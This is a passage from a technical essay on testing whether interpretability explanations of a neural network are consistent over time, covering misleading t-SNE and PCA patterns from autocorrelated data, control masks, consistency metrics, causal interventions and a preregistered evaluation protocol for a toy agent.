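A t-SNE plot of a version trained without these losses would have been a useful comparison. The researchers did train such a version on recordings of epileptic seizures, and tested it by masking the 15% of the input it ranked highest. This lowered the model's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates the classes, by about 0.35, compared with 0.38 for the full version. By this test, most of the explanations' faithfulness didn't depend on the losses that make the plot tidy.

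The paper also offers a proof that EXCAP's explanation can change by at most a constant multiple of the change in its input. A mask that never changes would also satisfy this limit. The proof replaces the sharp cuts between segments with a smooth approximation, but with real cuts, a tiny change in the input could move a boundary. In the researchers' noise test, the ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input rose from 1.9 to 4.5 as the noise became smaller, so it is unclear whether any limit holds for very small changes.

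*CGS-Mask* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds masks from strips, each a run of ones over consecutive time steps for one input feature. An evolutionary search combines, alters and shifts these masks to find the one that most affects the model's prediction. Lu and colleagues chose strips because people find scattered importance scores hard to read, which is a reasonable aim. But if a 20-step strip lies away from the ends of a 100-step episode, the mask changes only twice, whichever steps the strip covers. A fair control would use random strips of the same number and length, and the search already starts from random strip masks.

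Bhalla and colleagues trained high-level features to agree at adjacent tokens, using a contrastive loss that also discourages similarity between tokens from different texts. In their t-SNE plot, tokens from the same exam question cluster together, which is close to what the features were trained to do. Clusters of questions on the same topic are better evidence, because the training used no topic labels. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the topic from the features, and these did better than classifiers trained on other sparse autoencoders' features.

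Their smoothness score partly accounts for autocorrelation by dividing the change in each feature by the change in the model's activations. A lower score means a smoother feature. In one small language model, the high-level features scored 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the corresponding features of another method. The low-level features were rougher, at 0.17 compared with 0.13, and the overall scores were equal. The training seems to have separated smooth features from rough ones more than it made the features smoother overall.

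The projection can also be smooth by construction. *Uncovering Temporal Patterns in Visualizations of High-Dimensional Data* (2024) adds loss terms to t-SNE that make paths through time more coherent. One recommended setting gives the arrows between successive points uniform lengths. In a consistency plot, this would hide jumps, which are supposed to appear as long lines. The paper advises using the method only on data assumed to have meaningful temporal structure, but a consistency plot is meant to test that assumption.

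### Orderly pictures of random data

Random data can produce orderly projections if each point is close to the one before. The simplest example is a random walk, where each vector is the previous one plus random noise. In *Blessing of Dimensionality*, Morse generated random walks of 50 steps and projected them with t-SNE and UMAP. In two dimensions, neither method recovered the order of the steps. In 100 dimensions, both showed the walk as a simple line, because a walk in that many dimensions rarely returns near its earlier positions. UMAP showed independent random points as a shapeless blob and two separate random walks as two separate lines. Two episodes could likewise form two neat trails even if neither trail meant anything.

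PCA produces even more striking shapes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that, for a long walk in a very large number of dimensions, the k-th axis captures a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

For a random walk, the first PCA axis therefore captures about 61% of the variance on average, and the second about 15%. A PCA plot can capture three-quarters of the variance even when there is no pattern to find, so that share alone doesn't make the plot trustworthy.

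They also showed that the walk's position along the k-th axis after t of n steps follows the curve cos(πkt/n). The walk moves steadily from one side to the other on the first axis, and goes out and comes back on the second. Plotting the two axes against each other gives a parabola. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

Unlike a random walk, the activations in our invented network keep returning towards their average, a case Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed. With a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring steps, activations starting at their average would behave like a random walk for only about ten steps. In long runs, PCA's smooth curves fade, although they can reappear if the plot is dominated by a few directions in which the activations change much more slowly. A t-SNE plot can still place successive steps together in long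 runs because it depends mainly on near neighbours.

Researchers have mistaken such curves for discoveries. The forum post *the purposeful drunkard* describes how its author and a colleague plotted the output of a random sampling program, saw strangely regular curves and decided that the program must be biased in some hidden direction. The author later plotted random walks and recognised the shapes. The post also mentions plots of activations across a network's layers that people had interpreted as two behaviours, one growing with depth and the other peaking in the middle. PCA gives the same two curves for a random walk.

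A commenter on the post warns against dismissing every such curve. In a system that develops in stages, the turning point on the second axis tends to line up with the midpoint of its development. The shape of the curve alone can't distinguish this case from a random walk.

Neuroscientists have run into related problems. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses a study by Shinn in which PCA of smooth signals produced oscillating components that didn't correspond to oscillations in the data. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how small delays can have a similar effect. If every neuron responds with the same bump of activity at a slightly different time, PCA produces a component resembling the bump, followed by components resembling its first and second derivatives. Plotting the first two components against each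 other gives a loop. If the agent's highlighted units all responded to the door with slightly different delays, an analyst might mistake such a loop for a cycle in the agent's processing.

### Control masks

To separate the explanation from these other causes, the analyst can repeat the plot with control masks, which are chosen without knowledge of what matters to the model. Everything else should stay the same, including the activations, vector type and projection settings.

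The table gives expected squared distances in the invented network. The "real" masks come from a method that keeps nine of its ten units from one step to the next and chooses them without regard to their values.

| Masks | Neighbouring steps | Distant steps | What a clear difference from the real plot rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real masks | 2.9 | 20 | – |
| Constant mask: all 50 units at every step | 5 | 100 | The pattern is just the drift of the network's overall state |
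| Random fixed mask: ten units, kept throughout | 1 | 20 | Any ten units would give the same pattern |
| Random mask per step: ten units, drawn afresh | 16.2 | 20 | The method is picking at random at each moment |
| Unselected units: the 40 that the method leaves out | 5.9 | 80 | The rest of the network shows the same pattern |
| Real masks shifted in time | 2.9 | 20 | Smooth masks and smooth activations would give the pattern without matching each other |

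The arbitrary fixed mask brings neighbours closer together, relative to distant steps, than the real masks do. The test should therefore be whether the real plot has structure that its controls lack, not whether it is smoother than all of them, because a good explanation sometimes has to change and a fixed mask never does. For example, the real masks might separate walking from turning when random fixed masks don't.

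The analyst should draw several random fixed masks, because a single mask might include important units by chance. Plotting only ten of the unselected units at a time also helps, since more units average out more noise and can make the plot tidier. A matching pattern in the unselected units doesn't prove that the method chose badly, because the network may store the same information in several places.

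Random controls are useful in faithfulness tests too. On one heartbeat dataset in *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series*, masking the parts of the input that TimeX ranked highest reduced AUROC by 2.4%, while masking random parts reduced it by 4.6%. Without the random control, the 2.4% drop might have looked like weak evidence in TimeX's favour.

Shifted masks usually provide the closest comparison. The analyst keeps the activations in place and moves the whole sequence of masks, for instance by 50 steps, so that the mask from step 20 applies to the activations at step 70. Masks that run past the end of the episode wrap around to the beginning. Both sequences are as smooth as before, except where the last mask meets the first, but each mask is now paired with activations from a different moment. The shift should be long enough for the autocorrelation to fade. In the invented network,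 the autocorrelation falls to about 0.08 after 50 steps.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar control. The researchers tested whether a language model's past features help to reconstruct its later activations. When they replaced the past features with ones from shuffled documents but kept the real activations as the target, the improvement in reconstruction disappeared, so it had depended on matching the past features to the right text.

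If the correct explanation is the same ten units throughout the episode, shifting the masks changes nothing, and the real and shifted plots will be identical. So if the real plot matches a control plot, it provides no evidence for the explanation, but the explanation may still be right.

### Why shuffling single steps is too easy a test

Shuffling the time steps is a poor test of an explanation because it makes the trail disappear for almost any mask. If each mask stays with its own activations, shuffling doesn't change the set of vectors, so the same t-SNE plot remains valid and only the colours and the lines between successive points change. If a mask keeps the same ten arbitrary units throughout a long episode, shuffling raises the expected squared distance between successive steps from 1 to nearly 20. This useless explanation would beat its shuffled version simply because the activations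 are autocorrelated.

A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests a permutation test for PCA, which would compare the data with copies resampled to break up the correlations. If the resampling destroys the link between successive steps, this test has the same weakness. A random walk would pass easily, because its first axis captures about 61% of the variance and no axis in the scrambled copies would capture a comparable share.

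A better control keeps short stretches intact. *Stratified Palliobulbar and Midbrain Circuits Control the Timing and Acoustics*, a 2026 study of how brain circuits produce learned vocalisations, compares the main pattern of neural activity with the loudness of the sound. For the control, the researchers kept each burst of neural activity whole, cut the time between bursts into pieces of 1 to 5 milliseconds, and shuffled all the pieces. They repeated this 1,000 times. Shuffling preserved the bursts and the overall firing rate but not the original sequence.

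For a consistency plot, the analyst could cut the sequence of masks into blocks of about 50 steps and rearrange the blocks while leaving the activations in place. Within each block, the masks would change as smoothly as before. The analyst should ignore the lines that cross from one block to the next, because the rearrangement creates those jumps. A short episode of 100 steps has only two blocks and one way to swap them, so the analyst would need to exchange blocks between episodes instead, without matching similar moments. If the agent always reaches the door around step 80, masks from the end of one crossing will still fit the activations at the end of another.

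## How can the plot be turned into a test that could fail?

Control masks give a consistency plot a baseline, but the analyst can still choose the episode, layer, perplexity, seed and colours after seeing the results. A test needs the analyst to decide in advance which outcome would count as a failure. It also needs measurements from the original vectors, which the projection can't distort, and an intervention that shows whether the highlighted units matter.

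### Why an informal plot can hardly fail

Ten episodes, three layers, six perplexities and five seeds allow 900 different plots. If one plot in a hundred looks convincing by luck, the analyst can expect about nine convincing plots from a method that has found nothing. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls this a garden of forking paths, Gelman and Loken's phrase for the many defensible ways to carry out one analysis. Even an honest analyst who sees a tangled plot at a perplexity of 5 can decide that 5 was too low, but would never have questioned the setting if the plot had been tidy.

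In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that a visualisation can act as a Rorschach test that reinforces a researcher's biases. One of their examples is a study by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced all of a trained network's parameters with random ones. Many saliency methods still produced nearly the same heatmaps, which also resembled the output of a simple edge detector. People find edges striking, so the maps looked sensible whether or not they described the network.

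Leavitt and Morcos also show how to strengthen a hypothesis in four stages, using neurons that respond to a particular feature as their example. The table applies these stages to the agent in the room.

| Strength | Claim about the explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The explanations are coherent over time | Nothing, because "coherent" has no fixed meaning |
| Weak | Neighbouring steps lie close together on the plot | A scattered plot, though almost any fixed mask would pass |
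| Average | Overwriting the highlighted units makes the agent less likely to walk on | No change in behaviour |
| Strong | The mask keeps at least eight of its ten units while the agent walks, changes if the door moves but not if the wall changes colour, and matters more than ten comparable units | Any one of these predictions failing |

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a falsifiable claim about the cause of a model's behaviour needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on that unit, and clear criteria for success or failure. A consistency plot can at best suggest that something is stable.

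Some researchers now commit to their analyses in advance. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a language model's pretraining, recorded every confirmatory metric, threshold and predicted direction in version control before the relevant data existed or anyone had read it. It also listed results that would refute its claims, and two of the seven that applied occurred. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) preregistered two sets of follow-up analyses and listed separately those added later. An analyst can do the same for a consistency plot by writing the metric, threshold and predicted direction in a dated text file before making the plot.

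None of this is necessary when the plot is used only to generate hypotheses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for much stricter statistics in the field, exempts this kind of exploratory work.

### Measuring consistency without the plot

Three simple measures use the original masks or activations. Suppose, for example, that two methods each highlight four of the agent's units over six steps, and the agent starts to turn at step 4.

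| Step | Units highlighted by method A | Units highlighted by method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 4 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10, 11, 12, 13 |
| 5 | 7, 8, 9, 11 | 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| 6 | 7, 8, 11, 12 | 16, 17, 18, 19 |

The **overlap of successive masks** is the number of units in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Method A scores 3/5, or 0.6, from each step to the next, except at the start of the turn, where it scores 0, so its average is 0.48. Method B always keeps one unit and replaces three, so it scores 1/7, or about 0.14.

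The **distance ratio** is the average squared distance between successive steps divided by the average squared distance between distant steps (here, at least three apart). It is 3.2/8 = 0.40 for method A and 6/8 = 0.75 for method B. A ratio near 1 means neighbouring explanations are hardly more alike than distant ones.

The **share of nearest neighbours that are neighbours in time** is the proportion of steps whose most similar step comes immediately before or after them. Both methods score 1, compared with an average of 1/3 if the order of the steps meant nothing. Method B scores 1 because one shared unit is enough to make the next step the most similar. This measure has the same weakness as t-SNE. It doesn't change when every squared distance grows by the same amount, because it depends only on how the distances rank.

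The overlap detects that kind of noise. In the earlier example with 16,000 features, the method kept five features and picked fifteen at random. A t-SNE plot would still have shown neat clusters, but the overlap within a phase would have been only 5/35, or 0.14.

The distance ratio stays the same if all the distances become ten times as large, so the analyst should also report the average distances. No value of the ratio is good in itself. In the invented network with slowly changing units, keeping the same ten arbitrary units throughout gives a ratio of 0.05, while making a new random choice at each step gives 0.81. Each measure therefore needs the same control masks as the plot.

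Researchers in Poland and at the University of Santiago de Compostela in Spain have proposed a more elaborate score, the Temporal Consistency Index. As Ostrowski, Kaczmarek-Majer and Alonso-Moral (2026) explain in *Consistency of Explanations in Evolving Supervised Learning Contexts*, it follows a single number over time, such as the importance of one feature. A running average with a correction for recent trends predicts each value from earlier ones, so a steady drift costs little. Dividing the prediction error by the typical spread of the series gives a residual r_t, and by default the index is

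TCI = 1 − average of r_t² / (τ² + r_t²)

The setting τ determines how heavily a residual of a given size is penalized. A residual equal to τ gets a penalty of 0.5 at that step, and one three times as large gets 0.9. The maximum penalty is 1, so with 100 predicted steps, each step lowers the index by at most 0.01. A jump can lower it by more than that in total, because the running average may take several steps to catch up. The penalties for individual steps, which the researchers also report, are more useful than the index for finding jumps.

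The index was tested on simulated data that repeatedly switched between stable and disturbed periods. Two classifiers stayed accurate throughout, so worse predictions couldn't account for changes in the explanations. In the disturbed periods, inconsistency was high wherever the process generating the data changed completely. The index evidently responds to change, but the explanations probably should have changed there, so high inconsistency doesn't by itself show a fault.

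The index suits graded weights better than masks of zeros and ones. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation and gives a score of 1, meaning perfectly consistent, whenever that deviation is zero. Suppose a method highlights a unit at a random 20% of steps. The unit's mask value is zero at most steps, so its median absolute deviation is also zero, and the unit would score 1 despite the random highlighting.

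### Measuring how much the plot distorts

If the analyst still wants to show a plot, two standard scores measure how well it preserves neighbourhoods. **Trustworthiness** falls when steps that are neighbours on the plot are not neighbours in the original data. **Continuity** falls when neighbours in the data end up apart on the plot. For n steps and neighbourhoods of k steps,

trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σ_i Σ_j (r_ij − k)

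For each step i, the inner sum covers the false neighbours of i, which are the steps j that are among its k nearest on the plot but not in the data. The rank r_ij is 1 for the step most similar to i in the data, 2 for the next, and so on. With k = 10, a false neighbour of rank 11 adds 1 to the sum, while one of rank 99 adds 89. Continuity swaps the roles of the plot and the data.

These averages can hide the moments that matter most. If step 40 of a 100-step episode lands among the ten steps it resembles least, trustworthiness falls by only 0.01. It is better to score each step separately and mark the badly placed ones on the plot.

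Both scores also depend only on ranks. Bergam and colleagues' impostor of the single-cell data had the same nearest neighbours in the same order as the real data, so any given plot gets the same trustworthiness and continuity scores whether it is compared with the real data or the impostor. A high score means that the plot shows which points are nearest to each other, but not whether they are close in absolute terms.

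*Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews 133 papers on unreliable analysis with projections like t-SNE. It treats distortion as inevitable and recommends quality measures that match the task. Neighbourhood scores suit a consistency plot better than measures designed for clusters, because the plot is mainly used to judge which points are neighbours.

### Tests with a known answer

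A better test introduces a change at a known moment and checks whether the explanation changes then. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, did this with six stories that switch abruptly between scenes, such as a soccer goal, a rainstorm and a library. They tested summaries of a language model's overall state rather than masks, but the same test works for explanations.

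Representational Effective Theory (RET) trains an encoder to compress a model's activations up to the current token into 128 numbers, and a second network to predict the next 128 numbers from the current ones alone. This favours slowly changing information, such as the topic, over details of individual words. If the encoder always produced the same numbers, they would be perfectly predictable but useless. RET therefore takes the prediction target from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which tends to prevent this.

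One comparison method is the temporal sparse autoencoder. Bhalla and colleagues trained 20% of its features, the high-level ones, to have similar activations at adjacent tokens and to reconstruct as much of the activation vector as they can. The other 80% reconstruct the rest.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu used two main measures. Tortuosity is the sum of the cosine distances between consecutive tokens, divided by the distance between the first and last tokens. A low value means a direct path. Boundary contrast is the average cosine similarity between tokens in the same scene minus the average between tokens in different scenes. In the six-step example, method A has a boundary contrast of 0.67 and method B has 0.14.

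A third measure uses the word "and", which appears in different scenes. The measure is positive if each "and" is more similar to the rest of its scene than to the other occurrences of "and".

| Representation (Pythia-160M, a small language model) | Tortuosity | Boundary contrast | Score for "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 74.3 | 0.082 | −0.348 |
| Average of four recent activation vectors | 13.1 | 0.237 | 0.227 |
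| Standard sparse autoencoder | 76.5 | 0.032 | −0.483 |
| Temporal sparse autoencoder | 46.4 | 0.107 | −0.117 |
| RET | 16.9 | 0.643 | 0.527 |
| RET variant that reads only the current vector | 38.9 | 0.317 | 0.113 |

The simple average has the smoothest path, but it blurs the boundaries between scenes. Anyone who judged these methods by smoothness alone would choose it over RET.

Much of RET's advantage comes from using the whole history. The variant that uses only the current vector has about half the boundary contrast of full RET, but still three times that of the temporal sparse autoencoder. This variant is a fairer match for the temporal sparse autoencoder, which also works on one vector at a time. The simple average covers only four tokens, so a longer average would have been a harder comparison.

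Boundary contrast also depends on the geometry of each representation. If all the vectors share a large common component, their similarities might be 0.99 within scenes and 0.95 between them, a contrast of only 0.04 even if the boundary is sharp. An analyst can correct for this by comparing the true boundary's contrast with the distribution of contrasts at many randomly placed false boundaries.

A clean break between passages isn't always correct either. Bhalla and colleagues joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text. The most active features mostly changed where the passages met, but a few stayed active in later, unrelated passages. The researchers suggest that the model may retain earlier context, in which case a faithful explanation should show it.

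A more basic problem is that almost any representation of the input will change when the scene changes abruptly, including one that ignores the model. So a test of the agent needs two kinds of planted change. If the door moves, the explanation should change with the agent's route. Recolouring a wall that the agent ignores changes the camera image but should leave the explanation much the same.

The shifted-window test in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* covers this second situation, because the data only change position within a window of noise. On heartbeat data, integrated gradients applied to a recurrent network gave saliency rankings with a correlation of 0.995 across positions. But the method found only about 26% of the relevant region, because the network relied mainly on the latest time steps and the method kept highlighting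 those. Feature ablation applied to a transformer found about 80% of the region, even though its rankings had a correlation near zero. The correlation compares rankings only inside the relevant region, so this method could find the region and still rank the points within it inconsistently.

A network with random weights is another case where the answer is known, because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found that a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could predict the sentiment of film reviews from the model's activations with better than trivial accuracy. The analyst can run the same explanation method on an untrained copy of the agent, using the recorded camera images.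 If the copy's explanations are just as consistent as the real agent's, consistency is not evidence of what the real agent learned.

### Intervening on the highlighted units

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) separates the question of whether a network represents information from whether it uses that information. To test whether the agent uses the information in the ten highlighted units, the analyst can overwrite them during steady walking, for example with their values from a moment when the agent was turning, and measure how much the score for "move forward" falls.

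The size of the fall means little without a comparison, so the analyst repeats this with many other sets of ten units. The units in these control sets should vary about as much as the highlighted ones, because overwriting a unit that barely varies has little effect. If b of B control sets have at least as large an effect as the real set, the p-value is (b + 1) / (B + 1). With 99 control sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the p-value is at most 0.05 only if no more than four control sets match or exceed the real set's effect.

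The analyst should also check whether overwriting the highlighted units has the same effect wherever the same highlight appears. If the mask contains units 3, 8 and 12 at both step 20 and step 21, overwriting them should affect the agent similarly at both steps. If overwriting them stops the agent at step 20 but does nothing at step 21, the units' role has changed even though the masks match. Lee and colleagues report that in current research, the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs.

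Probabilities are a poor scale for this comparison. Suppose overwriting the units lowers the log-odds of walking forward, log(p / (1 − p)), by 2 at both steps. If the agent's probability of walking forward was 0.90 at step 20, it falls to 0.55. If it was 0.99 at step 21, it falls only to 0.93. Measured in probability, the effect at step 21 looks about a sixth as large as at step 20, even though the change in log-odds is the same.

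Ustaomeroglu and Qu also intervened, but on RET's summaries rather than on a mask. They steered a larger model towards a state associated with resolving ambiguity and counted words typical of hedging and checking. These words became more frequent in 30 of 33 prompts, compared with 20 of 33 when they steered with a sparse autoencoder. Steering towards randomly chosen states would show how much of the increase comes from simply disturbing the model.

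If overwriting the highlighted units has no effect, the explanation could still be right, because other units may do the same job. The analyst can then try the sufficiency test from the first section, which keeps the highlighted units and overwrites the other forty. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that removing a neuron from a trained network shows the effect of losing a neuron the network learned to rely on, but not whether the network needed to learn that neuron.

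### When altered activations are unlike any real ones

An intervention can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. Taking the first unit's value from the natural state (r, 0) and the second unit's value from the natural state (0, r) gives (r, r). Each value occurs naturally, but (r, r) is about 1.41r from the origin and therefore outside the disc.

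Grant and colleagues found that several common intervention methods produce such unnatural states. Some of these states are harmless because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, so the agent might stop walking for a reason unrelated to how it usually decides.

This concern matters when more than a linear output layer follows the agent's 50 units, or when the altered units are part of a memory that affects later steps. If the 50 units feed straight into a linear output layer, the concern doesn't apply to the agent's immediate choice, because the change in each action's score is a sum of separate contributions from the overwritten units, regardless of the other units' values.

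One response is to measure how unusual the altered state is. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, flags a state if its Mahalanobis distance from normal activations exceeds a default of 2. This distance accounts for how much each unit varies and how the units vary together. But if natural states in 50 dimensions follow a Gaussian distribution, a typical one has a distance of about 7, so a cut-off of 2 would flag nearly everything. The analyst should instead base the cut-off on natural activations from other episodes.

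Even a sensible cut-off may not catch the harmful cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention disturbed the model. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions had depended on them and were therefore false successes. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures identified the false successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The false successes were often closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were.

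Liu and Chen did better by repeating each intervention while holding later units within the range seen in natural runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the decision disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82 or higher when the hidden pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, as in the disc example, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

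Interventions optimised by an algorithm to succeed were especially likely to use the hidden pathways, which is a reason to fix the replacement values in advance rather than search for those with the largest effect. The problem seems less common in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in the GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on out-of-range activity, although the figure was about 30% for one type of optimised intervention in another model.

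### A protocol for the agent with 50 hidden units

The following protocol assumes that the analyst can replay an episode from the same starting point. The numbers are examples, and the analyst should use exploratory data to choose the actual values.

1. **Set episodes aside.** Record 30 crossings of the room and put 20 of them away unseen. Use the other ten to choose the explanation method, the type of vector and the plot settings.

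2. **Write down the predictions.** While the agent walks steadily, successive masks should share at least eight of their ten units, an overlap of 0.67. Replay each crossing with the door moved at step 40, and again with an irrelevant wall recoloured. At step 45, the mask in the moved-door replay should share at most five units with the original mask, and the mask in the recoloured replay at least eight. Overwriting the highlighted units should reduce the log-odds of walking forward more than overwriting comparable units. Save these predictions with a date, and state that the explanation fails if any of them is wrong.

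3. **Say when a test is void.** If the agent ignores the moved door or reacts to the new wall colour, the replay can't test the explanation. The record for *Natural Ungrokking* has a separate category for predictions that can't be scored, which prevents researchers from counting them later as passes.

4. **Build the controls.** Besides the control masks from the previous section, renumber the units at random and apply the same renumbering to every mask in every episode. If unit 3 becomes unit 41, it does so throughout. The new masks have exactly the same sizes, overlaps and moments of change as the real ones, but they mark arbitrary units. Exchange numbers only between units that vary by similar amounts, and make 99 such sets.

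5. **Treat each episode as one observation.** With a correlation of 0.95 between successive measurements, the average over 80 steps is only about as precise as an average of three independent measurements. Counting all 1,600 steps from the 20 episodes as independent would make the margin of error about five times too small. Calculate one average per episode instead.

6. **Intervene.** Average the effect of the real masks over the 20 held-out episodes and rank it among the 99 renumbered sets. No more than four should match or beat it. The real masks should also beat the median renumbered set in at least 15 episodes, which would happen about 2% of the time if each episode were a coin toss. The ranking is still necessary, because a fixed mask that contained important units by luck could win in every episode. Then check that units highlighted at successive steps have similar effects at both.

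7. **Draw the plot last.** Show the held-out episode with the median overlap and the one with the lowest, using the settings from the first step. Put the plot for one renumbered set beside each and mark the steps with low trustworthiness. For a plot of masks alone, renumbering leaves every distance unchanged, so the two pictures should look equally tidy. If the real plot looks messy although the explanation passed every test, publish it anyway.
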